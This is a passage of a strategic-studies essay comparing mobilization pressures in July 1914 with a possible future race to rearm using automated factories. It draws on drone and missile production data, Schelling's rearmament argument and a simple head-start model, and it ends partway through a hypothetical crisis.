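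| Next | Peace as it was before the crisis | Negotiated peace |
| Next | Continental war with allied support | Peace as it was before the crisis |
| Worst | Continental war without allies | Continental war without allies |

Trachtenberg argues that Germany took a risk and lost, while Copeland argues that it got the war it had wanted since late June. According to Copeland, French and Russian leaders may have welcomed war by the end of July, but only because they could see that Germany would not give them the option of peace. Both countries would have preferred to wait until Russia had finished its railways and enlarged its army.

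Copeland challenges other historians to explain why Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in 1912–13 but encouraged it in 1914. In February 1913 Bethmann wrote to Berchtold that using force just when a more favourable settlement might become possible would be "an error of incalculable magnitude". Copeland infers that Germany was not yet ready to fight. The letter could also mean that Bethmann hoped diplomacy would improve his position. Berchtold and Franz Joseph also had their own reasons for holding back in 1912–13, so German policy alone does not explain the contrast with 1914.

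Copeland also asks why Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, when it did not plan to fight there for weeks. He answers that Berlin wanted to stop Russia and Austria-Hungary from settling their quarrel. He quotes an admiral's diary, in which Moltke reacts to the supposed British offer that day by saying that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well. This is damaging evidence about Moltke, though he was very upset at the time. Copeland's other evidence is weaker. A German official supposedly told a neutral diplomat that Berlin feared only a Russian climbdown, and the diplomat told the British ambassador, who published the story in 1923.

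The war plan suggests a simpler reason for Germany's early declaration of war on Russia. German troops had to attack Liège within days, and Germany could hardly explain invading Belgium and France without being at war with Russia.

Bethmann's appeal to Vienna early on 30 July is the hardest thing for Copeland to explain. A chancellor who preferred a continental war to any settlement would have had little reason to threaten his only dependable ally to get a settlement. Van Evera argues that German leaders probably preferred a continental war to the status quo but did not want to fight Britain as well, so they tried to turn back when British neutrality began to look unlikely. His lecture notes place Copeland among those who think Germany preferred even a world war to the existing peace. In the forum, Copeland leaves Britain out of his ranking for simplicity, but this omits the fear of fighting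 Britain, which best explains Bethmann's change of course.

Jack Levy's *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990–91) handles this problem better because it treats a continental war and a world war as separate outcomes, and separates what each government wanted from what it could still get as the crisis went on. No government's first choice was a world war. Each decision closed off some alternatives, and German leaders made several of theirs while counting on Britain to stay out. Levy treats mobilization as a contributing cause, but not the main one. By 31 July, it had removed choices that Bethmann still had on 28 July.

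Schuker focuses more on German political culture than on rankings. He argues that nobody was threatening Germany in 1914. Berlin had no intelligence that Russia would become hostile once it had rearmed, and Prince Lichnowsky told his superiors that their fear of Russia was an old one that had never come true. Schuker also complains that Trachtenberg's 1991 essay refuted accidental-war explanations so well that it should have led him to blame Germany. Jervis, who is more sympathetic to the Germans, thinks that better policies might have existed but that their fear of a rearmed Russia was not unreasonable.

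Whether or not German leaders' fear of Russia was justified, it was mainly about 1917, which suggests a preventive war more than a preemptive one. Bethmann later said that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". Railways were part of this motive too, because German leaders expected Russia's new lines to make their war plan unworkable. That expectation may have done more to bring about war than the mobilization schedules in force in 1914.

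There is strong evidence that Germany's leaders knowingly risked a continental war and that some of its generals wanted one. The evidence is weaker for Copeland's claim that Bethmann set out to cause one from the start.

### When a first-mover advantage rules out a bargain

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives a way to calculate how large a first-mover advantage must be before it can cause a war by itself. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. A wins a war with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if it strikes second. War costs A the amount c_A and B the amount c_B, on the same scale.

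If A strikes first, it can expect p_f − c_A, so it will reject any peaceful share smaller than that. If B strikes first, it can expect 1 − p_s − c_B, so it will let A have no more than p_s + c_B. Both can accept a peaceful division only if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum offer:

p_f − c_A ≤ p_s + c_B, or p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B

The gain from striking first must therefore be no larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, which are 0.30 when each side's cost is 0.15.

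| | Smaller advantage | Larger advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning if it strikes first | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A's chance of winning if it strikes second | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Gain from striking first | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Smallest share A will accept | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Largest share B will let A have | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Peaceful bargain | Any share for A from 0.45 to 0.55 | None |

With the larger advantage, every division gives at least one state a reason to attack. For example, A can do better by attacking if it gets 0.50, but B can do better by attacking if A gets 0.55. War can therefore start even if neither state is greedy or mistaken. Both might prefer a peaceful split to the war they end up fighting, but neither can trust the other to keep to it.

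The smaller advantage is also dangerous. If it made no difference who struck first and A's chance of winning was always 0.50, any share from 0.35 to 0.65 would keep the peace. An advantage of 0.20 shrinks the width of that range from 0.30 to 0.10. Fearon points out that a narrow range makes other problems worse, because each side has less room to misjudge what the other will accept. He suggests that this happened in 1914, when a few signals of resolve were enough to commit both sides to war.

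Nobody can assign reliable numbers to 1914, but it is hard to see how the condition for a bargain could have failed if the dispute was only about punishing Serbia. Moltke expected the war to ruin European civilization for decades, and a head start of two to four days would have had to improve a state's chances enormously to outweigh such losses. But Fearon measures losses against the value of the prize, so the same losses count for less when a government thinks more is at stake. Leaders in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg all came to believe that the quarrel threatened their survival as great powers.

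Fearon's condition leaves out much of what made July 1914 difficult. It assumes two states that agree on the odds and can divide the prize, while the crisis involved allies, a prize that was hard to split, and generals who disagreed with their ministers. It treats striking first as a single act, although a state in 1914 could gain an advantage by mobilizing first without attacking. It also doesn't account for time, so it omits detection delay and the burden of staying mobilized, which put so much pressure on Israel in 1967. Fearon handles the fear of future decline as a separate problem, but in Berlin it was mixed up with the fear of losing time now.

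### How often states preempt

Wars that begin mainly from fear of an imminent attack seem to be rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 in the Correlates of War dataset, which generally includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He counted a war as preemptive if the attacker started it primarily because it expected to be attacked soon. Only three wars, about 4 per cent, met this definition: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack in 1967. Reiter also found other motives in all three. He argues that leaders hesitate to strike first partly because they do not want to look like the aggressor, which fits the French cabinet's behaviour in 1914.

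Two of the three cases are doubtful under Reiter's own definition. Germany feared that Russia would gain time, but it did not expect a Russian invasion within days unless a war had already begun. Israel had much better reason to fear an Egyptian attack in late May 1967 than on the morning Israel struck. A stricter count might leave only China. Van Evera's wider definition also covers a state that mobilizes to forestall its rival's mobilization, so it would include 1914.

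Reiter's list also includes only wars, so it cannot show how often states faced the same pressure and resisted it. It omits the winter of 1912–13, for example, because Austria-Hungary and Russia did not fight. Sorting wars by their main cause hides smaller effects as well. A first-mover advantage can shorten a crisis or narrow the range of acceptable bargains without being the main cause of the war, and it did both in 1914.

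### Five conditions for dangerous mobilization pressure

Mobilization is most dangerous when a state can gain a lot by starting first, when its preparations look like an attack, and when it cannot easily reverse them. The danger grows if the state's plans pull in other states and if its leaders do not understand those plans. The powers of 1914 met these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | Rating for 1914 | Main evidence |
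|---|---|---|
| Large gain from starting first | Medium, though many leaders thought it was high | A secret start could gain two to four days at most. Germany had a stronger reason to hurry at Liège, where it needed surprise. |
| Preparation that resembles attack | High | Calling up reservists and clearing railways served both defence and attack. Germans mistook Russia's preparatory measures for mobilization. |
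| Steps hard to reverse | Medium before general mobilization, high after it | Nicholas II stopped one general order within hours. No great power stood down after its general mobilization had begun. |
| Plans that pull in other states | Very high | Germany's plan for a war with Russia began with an attack on Belgium and France. |
| Leaders who do not understand the plans | Medium | Most knew that mobilization would probably mean war. Sazonov misjudged its secrecy, and Bethmann may have learned of the Liège attack only on 31 July. |

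Countries differed greatly in ways these ratings don't show. Russia could mobilize its army and hold it behind the frontier, and Britain could ready its fleet without causing much alarm. Germany's plan met all five conditions, because it relied on a quick start, made mobilization almost inseparable from attack, and required a surprise that even the chancellor may not have known about.

Israel in 1967 had much more to gain from striking first than any power did in 1914, because it could destroy most of its enemies' aircraft in a morning. But its plans did not require attacking a state outside the dispute, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union joined the fighting. In 1914 the German army invaded Belgium, which had no part in the dispute over Serbia, eight days before Austria-Hungary's main attack on Serbia was due to begin.

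## How fast automated industry could rebuild an arsenal

In 1914 the rifles, guns and trained reservists already existed, and mobilization brought them together in about two weeks. Rearmament is slower because a state first has to make the weapons. Ukraine can now move a small drone from prototype to the front in weeks, but most weapons still take months or years. Industrial robots have so far done little to shorten that time.

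### Four times between a decision and an arsenal

"Rearmament in weeks" could refer to the time needed for any of four stages. First, a government decides what to build, finds the money and finishes a working design. Second, it converts or builds a factory, installs machinery and hires staff. Third, the factory delivers its first usable weapons, which ends the lead time. Fourth, output rises enough to change the military balance, which can take years longer. Some of this work can overlap, but a late design change can delay everything that depends on it.

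The armed forces also need time to train crews, move the weapons to the front and keep them supplied. They can train operators while the factory is being built, if they have enough weapons to practise with. Supply is a bigger problem in a long war. In an opinion essay, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) writes that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. At that rate an army would use up a stock of 100,000 in five to ten days.

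Russia's jet-powered attack drones show how much these times can differ. This history comes from UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*, which relies on the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express. Ukrainian forces shot down one of the first jet drones in January 2024. By February 2025 Russia was setting up production of the Geran-3, but Ukrainian interceptors could catch it, and Russia dropped it. Russia test-launched the newer Geran-4 between October and December 2025, and by September 2026 it was making about 3,000 Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones a month.

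The whole process took about two and a half years, but the Geran-4 went from test launches to mass production in less than a year. Russia imported small Chinese turbojets sold as civilian products instead of developing and building its own engines.

### American factories in 1940–42

In August 1940 the US Army ordered 1,000 tanks from Chrysler, a car maker that had no tank factory. Chrysler built one near Detroit and finished its first pilot tank in April 1941, eight months after the order. The plant didn't reach its peak of nearly 900 tanks a month until December 1942, 28 months after the order.

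Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, compared how fast production grew before and after sudden surges in demand. Their yearly growth rates convert into these doubling times:

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0× | 4.65× | 5.4 months |
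| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 5.6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0× | 1.7× | 16 months |

If output doubles every D months, multiplying it by M takes D × log₂ M months. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or a year and a half at the American tank rate. A country would have to double its output every three weeks to achieve that increase in ten weeks. None of these wartime industries grew nearly that fast, even with a government directing the economy. Synthetic rubber, which grew fastest, took four years to build up from almost nothing.

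Factories have not become much quicker to set up since 1940. Denain and Rivière find that retooling an American car plant takes six to ten months, about as long as Chrysler took to produce its first tank. Building a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries. In China it usually takes ten to twelve months, and six to nine at best. A state that wants a large increase in output within weeks therefore needs suitable factories before the crisis starts.

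### How many drones the factories make

Ukraine has expanded drone production faster than any other current example, although estimates of its output differ widely. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn estimate in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* that it made four million drones and other uncrewed systems in 2025, and they expect five to six million in 2026. Euromaidan Press gives a higher forecast in *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was already making ten million a year and wanted to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

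Zelensky's figure may be closer to what the factories could make than to what they deliver. Horowitz and colleagues report that $25 billion to $40 billion of Ukraine's arms production capacity is underused for lack of money. A state would need spare capacity like this to raise output in weeks.

Ukrainian companies made 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022, according to *Building the Arsenal*, a 2025 study by Ukraine's Snake Island Institute. Output reached four million in 2025, doubling in less than four months on average. But Ukraine also imported about 530,000 drones in 2022, nearly all of them Chinese. Including imports, total supply grew about 7.5-fold, doubling roughly once a year. Much of the early growth in domestic output came from moving final assembly out of China. By 2026 Ukraine was assembling about 99 per cent of its own drones, according to an interview in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine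 Scaled to Millions of Drones*.

Most of these are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video link. Ukraine makes far fewer long-range drones, which need bigger airframes and engines. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) put long-range output at about 300 a day in August.

Russia makes about 10,000 drones a month, according to estimates that HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence service, gave the news outlet NV in October 2026. NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* breaks this down into roughly 4,000 jet-powered drones, 2,000 propeller-driven Geran-2s, and the rest, which includes decoys and reconnaissance drones. The total appears to leave out small FPV drones. Other Ukrainian estimates of jet-drone output are lower, at 3,000 a month from Defense Express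 and 2,000 from the news agency RBC-Ukraine, cited in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*.

China probably has the greatest capacity, but good figures are scarce. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026. His source is a page of statistics about DJI, a maker of civilian drones, so the number is a rough guide to industrial capacity rather than a count of weapons.

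Even simple drones can be slow to arrive when the industry is small, as in the United States. The Pentagon had ordered 22,320 under a programme to buy them quickly and cheaply, but manufacturers had shipped fewer than 3,000 when Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2026. The Pentagon's December 2025 plan aims for 300,000 by 2027, which is less than a month of Ukrainian output at the 2025 rate.

### Shells, missiles and ships

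The US Army spent $469 million on a plant in Mesquite, Texas, that was planned to be highly automated and make metal parts for 155mm artillery shells. Two years after construction, the plant had not produced any parts, according to *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* (CBS News), which covers a July 2026 report by the Pentagon's inspector general. *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (Peck, 2026) reports that such problems have upset the army's plans to make more shells.

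Other American ammunition is late too. *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026) reports that a contractor delivered only 1.5 per cent of the new 120mm tank rounds due between 2021 and 2026. In November, *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reported a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces need. New machinery cannot make up for the lack of such a plan.

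Russia has had more success with automated assembly at Alabuga, its main long-range drone complex. NV reports that the authorities have greatly enlarged the automated lines and airframe-moulding workshops there. Automation can multiply output once a production process works, but the process at Mesquite did not work yet.

HUR's figures for stocks and output also allow a comparison between drones and missiles. The last column below divides the stock by monthly output to show how long Russia would need to replace its stock at the same rate of production.

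| Russian weapon | Estimated stock | Estimated monthly output | Time to replace the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran attack drones | 6,200 | About 6,000 | 1 month |
| Iskander-M ballistic missile | 115 | Up to 65 | 2 months |
| RM-48U, a converted air-defence missile | Up to 400 | 40 | 10 months |
| Kalibr cruise missile | Over 450 | 29 | 16 months |
| Zircon hypersonic missile | Over 120 | About 4 | 28 months |
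| Onyx anti-ship missile | Over 600 | About 8 | 6 years |

These numbers come from Russia's wartime enemy and are uncertain. RBC-Ukraine, for example, puts the stock of propeller-driven attack drones alone at about 10,000, which would take five months to replace at 2,000 a month. The Iskander's short replacement time also partly reflects a small stock, presumably because Russia fires these missiles almost as fast as it makes them. But the gap in replacement time between drones and the most complex missiles is too large for such errors to explain. Every production line in the table was already running, so a state starting from nothing would take longer.

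Large warships take even longer to build. A destroyer takes several years, even in a yard that has built the same class before. Ukraine has avoided part of this problem by using uncrewed boats. Horowitz and colleagues describe how these boats, built without a specialized shipyard, have shot down Russian aircraft and threatened ships in port hundreds of nautical miles away. The boats can keep an enemy fleet in harbour, but they cannot carry an army across a sea or escort merchant ships for weeks.

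### Which countries have the robots

Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and now have about five million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The new robots were distributed very unevenly.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| China | 354,000 |
| United States | Almost 38,500 |
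| Japan | 36,219 |
| South Korea | 30,000 |
| Germany | Fewer than 25,000 |
| India | Almost 10,500 |

China installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States. These robots work in all kinds of factories, so the figures show which countries could automate arms production more easily, but they are little evidence of how far any has done so.

The federation expects installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. That is growth of about 7 per cent a year, which would double installations in roughly ten years. The forecast assumes a fairly normal market and does not allow for a sudden leap in what robots can do.

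### What automation does not yet shorten

A robot can assemble a drone only if the parts have arrived. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukrainian companies make 25 per cent of the flight controllers for the country's FPV drones and 14 per cent of the thermal cameras and electric motors. Ukraine makes none of the tiny components that manufacturers solder onto circuit boards. The Snake Island Institute found that Chinese export restrictions had tripled the price of some parts and stopped some production lines.

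Magnets are a particular weakness, because every electric drone motor needs them. According to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, China makes 90 to 98 per cent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors, and more than 80,000 components in about 1,900 American weapons systems depend on minerals that China controls. Faster assembly would use up existing stocks of these materials sooner.

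Other countries can build their own plants for such materials, but slowly. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia's secret drone math*, describes leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. The plant could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output by 78 per cent, but only by 2029, a wait of three years. Those figures imply that Russia was making about 36,000 such drones a year, half of HUR's current estimate, so the percentage is probably out of date.

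Robots can fill shells faster, but the chemicals in explosives and propellants still need time to react, dry or harden, and a plant has to keep dangerous processes far apart. Adding capacity therefore means building more chemical plants, which nobody can do safely in a few weeks.

Automated factories also depend on precise machinery. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that current supplies of two types would allow at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025, even if no other industry used any. They think manufacturers could expand reducer production 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, so this limit would slow a build-up for a few years but not stop it.

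Testing is hard to hurry because some faults appear only when a weapon is used. NV reports that some of Russia's Kh-101 cruise missiles failed to separate cleanly from their bombers, and whole batches had to go back to the factory. Russia also suspended production of its Kinzhal missile because it kept missing its targets. An automated line that started production before such faults were found would have made more faulty missiles.

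These factories also need electricity. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, modeled a very rapid robot boom in which the American power supply takes about four years to double.

### Robots that build robots

These limits might matter less if robots could build more robots, and the factories and power stations to go with them. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, call this an "industrial explosion". In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they describe three phases: AI would first direct human workers, then machines would reproduce themselves without human labour, and finally factories would build things with atomic precision. They discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week, and the limits that natural resources would set.

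Davidson and MacAskill argue that if a country doubled its number of factories today, it would not have enough people to work in them. If factories could also make robot workers, each round of production could supply the factories and workers for a larger one. Output could then keep doubling without new scientific ideas, which is why they think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for industry than for software.

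*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates the fastest rate at which industry as a whole could expand if it put all its output into growth. Binder assumes that AI can do all human work, mental and physical. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment each holds.

| Binder's assumptions | Time for output to double |
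|---|---|
| Full automation, with all output reinvested | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Starting from today's economy | Several years for overall output |

American tank production doubled faster than this in the Second World War, but tank factories could draw steel and workers from the rest of the economy. Binder's system also has to expand its mines, steelworks and power stations.

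None of Binder's estimates is close to a week. Doubling every week would increase output about a thousandfold in ten weeks and would require production methods very different from those in his tables. Atomically precise manufacturing might be one, but nobody can yet do it on an industrial scale. Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a worker paid $30 an hour, but that does not mean robots could double their own number in six weeks.

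The most immediate objection is that robots are not good enough yet. Vision of Humanity cites Stanford University researchers' finding that AI-powered robots still fail at nine in ten everyday tasks. Binder accepts that AI cannot yet do all human work, but expects robots to improve quickly once AI can do every job people now do remotely.

Some jobs might also prove impossible to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This answer is good over several years but weaker over several weeks, because a former driver cannot learn to run an explosives plant that quickly.

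Binder also argues that regulation and slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer than those that banned them. He may underestimate how long governments can agree to restrict a dangerous technology, but his argument would still apply if some countries banned the robots.

Denain and Rivière are more cautious about timing and leave self-building robots out of their main estimates. They expect robots to speed up robot production only after several waves of factories have put many robots to work. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think worldwide production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, up from about 16,000 in 2025. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year, because makers can expand without waiting for large purpose-built factories.

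An industrial explosion that began during a crisis would therefore be too slow to rearm a country in time. One that had already happened could matter much more. After four yearly doublings, a country would have 16 times its original industrial output, and using even a small part of that for weapons would produce a great many. General-purpose robots might also switch products with new software and tools, whereas a car plant now needs months of retooling. Nobody has yet shown that robots can do this on a large scale.

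### Which weapons could be ready in weeks

The table gives each weapon's most plausible lead time with current methods, and what would have to be true for it to arrive within weeks.

| Weapon | Plausible lead time now | What a lead time of weeks would require |
|---|---|---|
| Small FPV drones | Weeks, where the industry already exists | Stocks of motors, chips, batteries and explosives |
| Long-range drones and uncrewed boats | Weeks for an existing model, a year or more for a new one | A tested design, idle production lines and stocks of engines |
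| Artillery shells | Weeks from a working line, often years from a new plant | Idle lines, and explosives and propellant already made |
| Cruise and ballistic missiles | Months from a working line, years for a new design | Idle lines, and finished engines and guidance systems in store |
| Large warships | Years | No plausible assumption |

Only small drones have reached a lead time of weeks in practice, and only in countries that had already built up the industry. Automation could plausibly bring long-range drones and shells down to weeks too, if a state kept spare factories and large stocks of parts in peacetime. A few missiles might come off an idle production line within weeks, but a new missile arsenal would probably still take many months.

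These lead times measure only how long it takes to produce the first usable weapons. Building 10,000 long-range drones would take about 33 days at Ukraine's August 2026 production rate, or ten days at the 1,000 a day it hopes to reach. The crews, launch sites and supplies for those drones would have to be ready just as quickly.

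## A race to rearm: who gains by starting first

If two rival states could both deliver new weapons within weeks, each would have to consider what the other could build by next month and whether it had already started, not just the weapons it already had. Thomas Schelling studied this problem for nuclear weapons and concluded that a disarmed world could be more dangerous than an armed one. His argument applies only partly to drones and missiles, because today's states have large armed forces and no single drone can destroy a city.

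### Schelling's argument

Schelling's starting point is that disarmament delays a war effort but does not prevent one. In the passages of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reproduces, he notes that almost none of the munitions American forces used in the Second World War existed in September 1939. The United States rearmed and fought. Any disarmed country can do the same unless, at the outset, an enemy destroys its capacity to make weapons and then keeps it from rebuilding.

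He then imagined two rivals that had given up their nuclear weapons but still knew how to make them. They might not be able to rebuild equally fast, and the difference in their lead times could decide the conflict, whether rebuilding took days or months. The side that expected to be first with a few dozen megatons would expect to dominate the other. (A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.)

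The slower side would then have a strong reason to stop the race before it lost. It could use ordinary explosives, commandos or saboteurs to destroy its rival's nuclear plants, so it would not need nuclear weapons. Schelling compared these plants to the king in chess, which a player must protect above all else. A state could win by keeping its own plants working and destroying its rival's, without defeating the rival's army.

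More than forty years later, in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) applied the argument to a campaign by Henry Kissinger and other former American officials to abolish nuclear weapons. He thought it misleading to ask whether a country "had" the bomb. Switzerland did not really have an army, he wrote, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. A country's nuclear strength was likewise a schedule of how many weapons it could produce by what date. The United States had needed about five years to build its first two weapons, but India, which had already made some, might need a few weeks or less.

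Schelling expected former nuclear powers to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans", practise them and choose one another's nuclear plants as targets. The first state to finish a weapon might bomb its rival's plants while it continued to build weapons. It might instead demand that the rival let in inspectors to find the plants, or strike at the rival's leaders and call for surrender. Each government would say it was defending itself.

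He also considered a calmer possibility, in which each state deterred the others from rearming by promising to match them at once. But a state that rushed to match its rival might be doing so to get a weapon it could use on the rival's plants.

### Is the urge to strike irresistible?

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, the disarmament researcher Bollfrass (2009) replied that Schelling relied too heavily on the idea that a handful of nuclear weapons could rule the world. Bollfrass drew on the writer Ward Wilson to argue that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, Union troops burned Atlanta and took Richmond, the Confederate capital, but the war ended only when they surrounded the Confederate armies.

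Bollfrass also argued that the great powers would not disarm until they had improved their relations and agreed on a swift conventional response to cheating. Governments would still have plans to rearm, but they would weigh the consequences before using them.

The Civil War example doesn't address Schelling's main worry, which was that the first weapons would be used against the rival's nuclear plants. The political argument is also incomplete, because relations might well be good when states disarm but could have broken down by the time of a crisis twenty years later.

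Bollfrass's doubt about the urge to preempt has better support. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but never attacked the Soviet bomb programme. Israel did bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, using ordinary aircraft, much as Schelling had foreseen. Governments have sometimes acted on this urge and sometimes resisted it, so the evidence falls short of Schelling's claim that it "would dominate".

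In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) is sceptical of Schelling's reading of the past and argues that Schelling and other strategists often had misguided ideas about surprise attack and arms races. Gavin also finds a tension in Schelling's advice. Schelling wanted both superpowers to feel safe enough to wait, but in a 1961 memorandum on Berlin he proposed using nuclear weapons to frighten the Soviet Union into bargaining.

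Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later described the flaw in that proposal. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve, until somebody decided to launch an all-out strike. The same risk limits what a state could gain by finishing a weapon first. The state can make threats safely only until its rival can answer them, which may not take long.

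Conventional weapons weaken Schelling's argument further, because a state would need thousands of drones or missiles to dominate a large rival. Factories can also survive attacks. Ukrainian drones struck Russia's Alabuga complex in April 2024, but Russia's drone output kept growing. But bombing a drone factory is a much smaller step than using a nuclear weapon, so a government might take it sooner.

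### A simple model of the race

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate what a head start is worth under different conditions. It does not predict any real conflict.

State A starts to rearm in secret, and State B starts as soon as it notices. The warning time B has before A builds its first weapon is A's lead time minus B's detection delay.

| | Slow rearmament | Fast rearmament |
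|---|---|---|
| A's lead time | 730 days | 21 days |
| B's detection delay | 30 days | 28 days |
| B's warning before A's first weapon | 700 days | None |

With fast rearmament, A has its first weapons a week before B knows that anything has happened. Yet A's head start is almost the same as with slow rearmament, because B begins 28 days late in the fast case and 30 days late in the slow one. In the slow case, B has 700 days of warning in which to negotiate, look for allies or work faster, and it could catch up by shortening its two-year programme by only about 4 per cent. In the fast case, B cannot catch up by working faster, because the whole programme takes 21 days, which is less than A's head start.

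Unequal lead times, which worried Schelling, also give the faster side a head start. If side A needs 21 days to rearm and side B needs 60, A will finish 39 days before B even if they start on the same day.

Now suppose that both sides have the same lead time, start with no weapons and then make r weapons a day. A has a head start of d days. If t is the number of days since A's first delivery, A has rt weapons, and B has r(t − d) once its own deliveries begin. A has at least k times as many weapons as B as long as

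t ≤ kd / (k − 1)

With a 7-day head start, A therefore leads by at least three to one until day 10.5 and by at least two to one until day 14. Three to one is an old and crude rule of thumb for the superiority an attacker needs against a prepared defender. The output r cancels out of the formula, so larger factories on both sides would not make A's three-to-one lead last longer.

Standing forces reduce the advantage of starting first. If each side starts with S weapons, the ratio of A's weapons to B's peaks at 1 + rd/S on day d, just before B's first new weapons arrive. If each side starts with 1,000 weapons and produces 100 a day, a 7-day head start gives A a peak ratio of 1.7 to 1.

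| Days after A's first delivery | No standing forces: A and B | Ratio | 1,000 standing weapons each: A and B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 700 and 0 | B has none | 1,700 and 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 10.5 | 1,050 and 350 | 3.0 | 2,050 and 1,350 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 1,400 and 700 | 2.0 | 2,400 and 1,700 | 1.4 |
| 28 | 2,800 and 2,100 | 1.3 | 3,800 and 3,100 | 1.2 |

How well standing forces protect B depends on how fast factories can make weapons. If each side could make 1,000 weapons a day, A would have 8,000 against B's 1,000 on day 7. A force that is large enough today could be far too small once factories are automated.

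Output might also grow during the race, if factories and robots can build more of themselves. Suppose output and stocks double every D days. A is then d days further along the same growth curve, so it has 2^(d/D) times as many weapons as B for as long as the doubling continues.

| Doubling time | Lasting ratio with a 7-day head start | Lasting ratio with a 28-day head start |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2.0 | 16 |
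| 30 days | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 5.6 months, as for American tanks in the Second World War | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| 1 year, Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy | 1.01 | 1.05 |

A lasting lead is worse for B than one that fades, but the lead is large only if doubling is extremely fast. At the American tank rate, a month's head start would give A 12 per cent more weapons than B.

Standing forces offer less protection if doubling is fast. They delay A's lead, but after enough doublings the original 1,000 weapons make little difference. The doubling would stop when parts, materials or electricity ran short, and A's lead would then begin to fade again.

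### Why factories would become targets

The most serious thing the model leaves out is the possibility that A uses its early weapons to attack B's factories. With steady output and no standing forces, A has 700 weapons on day 7. If A doesn't use them, its lead falls below two to one after day 14.

Suppose instead that A fires all 700 and destroys half of B's plants. A has no weapons left that day, but it still makes 100 a day while B makes only 50. A then keeps a two-to-one lead until B repairs its plants, so the attack turns a temporary advantage into a lasting one. This is why Schelling expected the plants to be the first targets.

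The attack is less attractive if each side also began with 1,000 weapons, because both would have 1,000 left afterwards and B could use its own against A's plants. It is far from certain that 700 drones could destroy half of a country's weapons plants, as Russia's experience at Alabuga suggests.

The model treats all weapons as equally good and assumes that crews, launch sites and targets are ready for them. It leaves out allies, losses in combat and shortages of imported parts. It also assumes that B knows when A started, which B would have to guess in a real crisis.

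### A hypothetical crisis

Two neighbouring states quarrel over an island. Each has 1,000 long-range attack drones and a group of automated plants that normally make delivery drones. The plants have the parts for attack drones in stock. After a change of software and tools, they can deliver their first attack drones in 21 days and then make 100 a day.

B is holding an air exercise it planned months ago. A's government fears the exercise is cover for an attack, so it quietly orders its factories to switch to weapons production.

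| Day | State A | State B | Attack drones: A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Orders its plants to switch | Continues its exercise | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| 3 | Stops taking civilian orders | Notices the change but suspects a large commercial contract | 1,000 and 1,000 |
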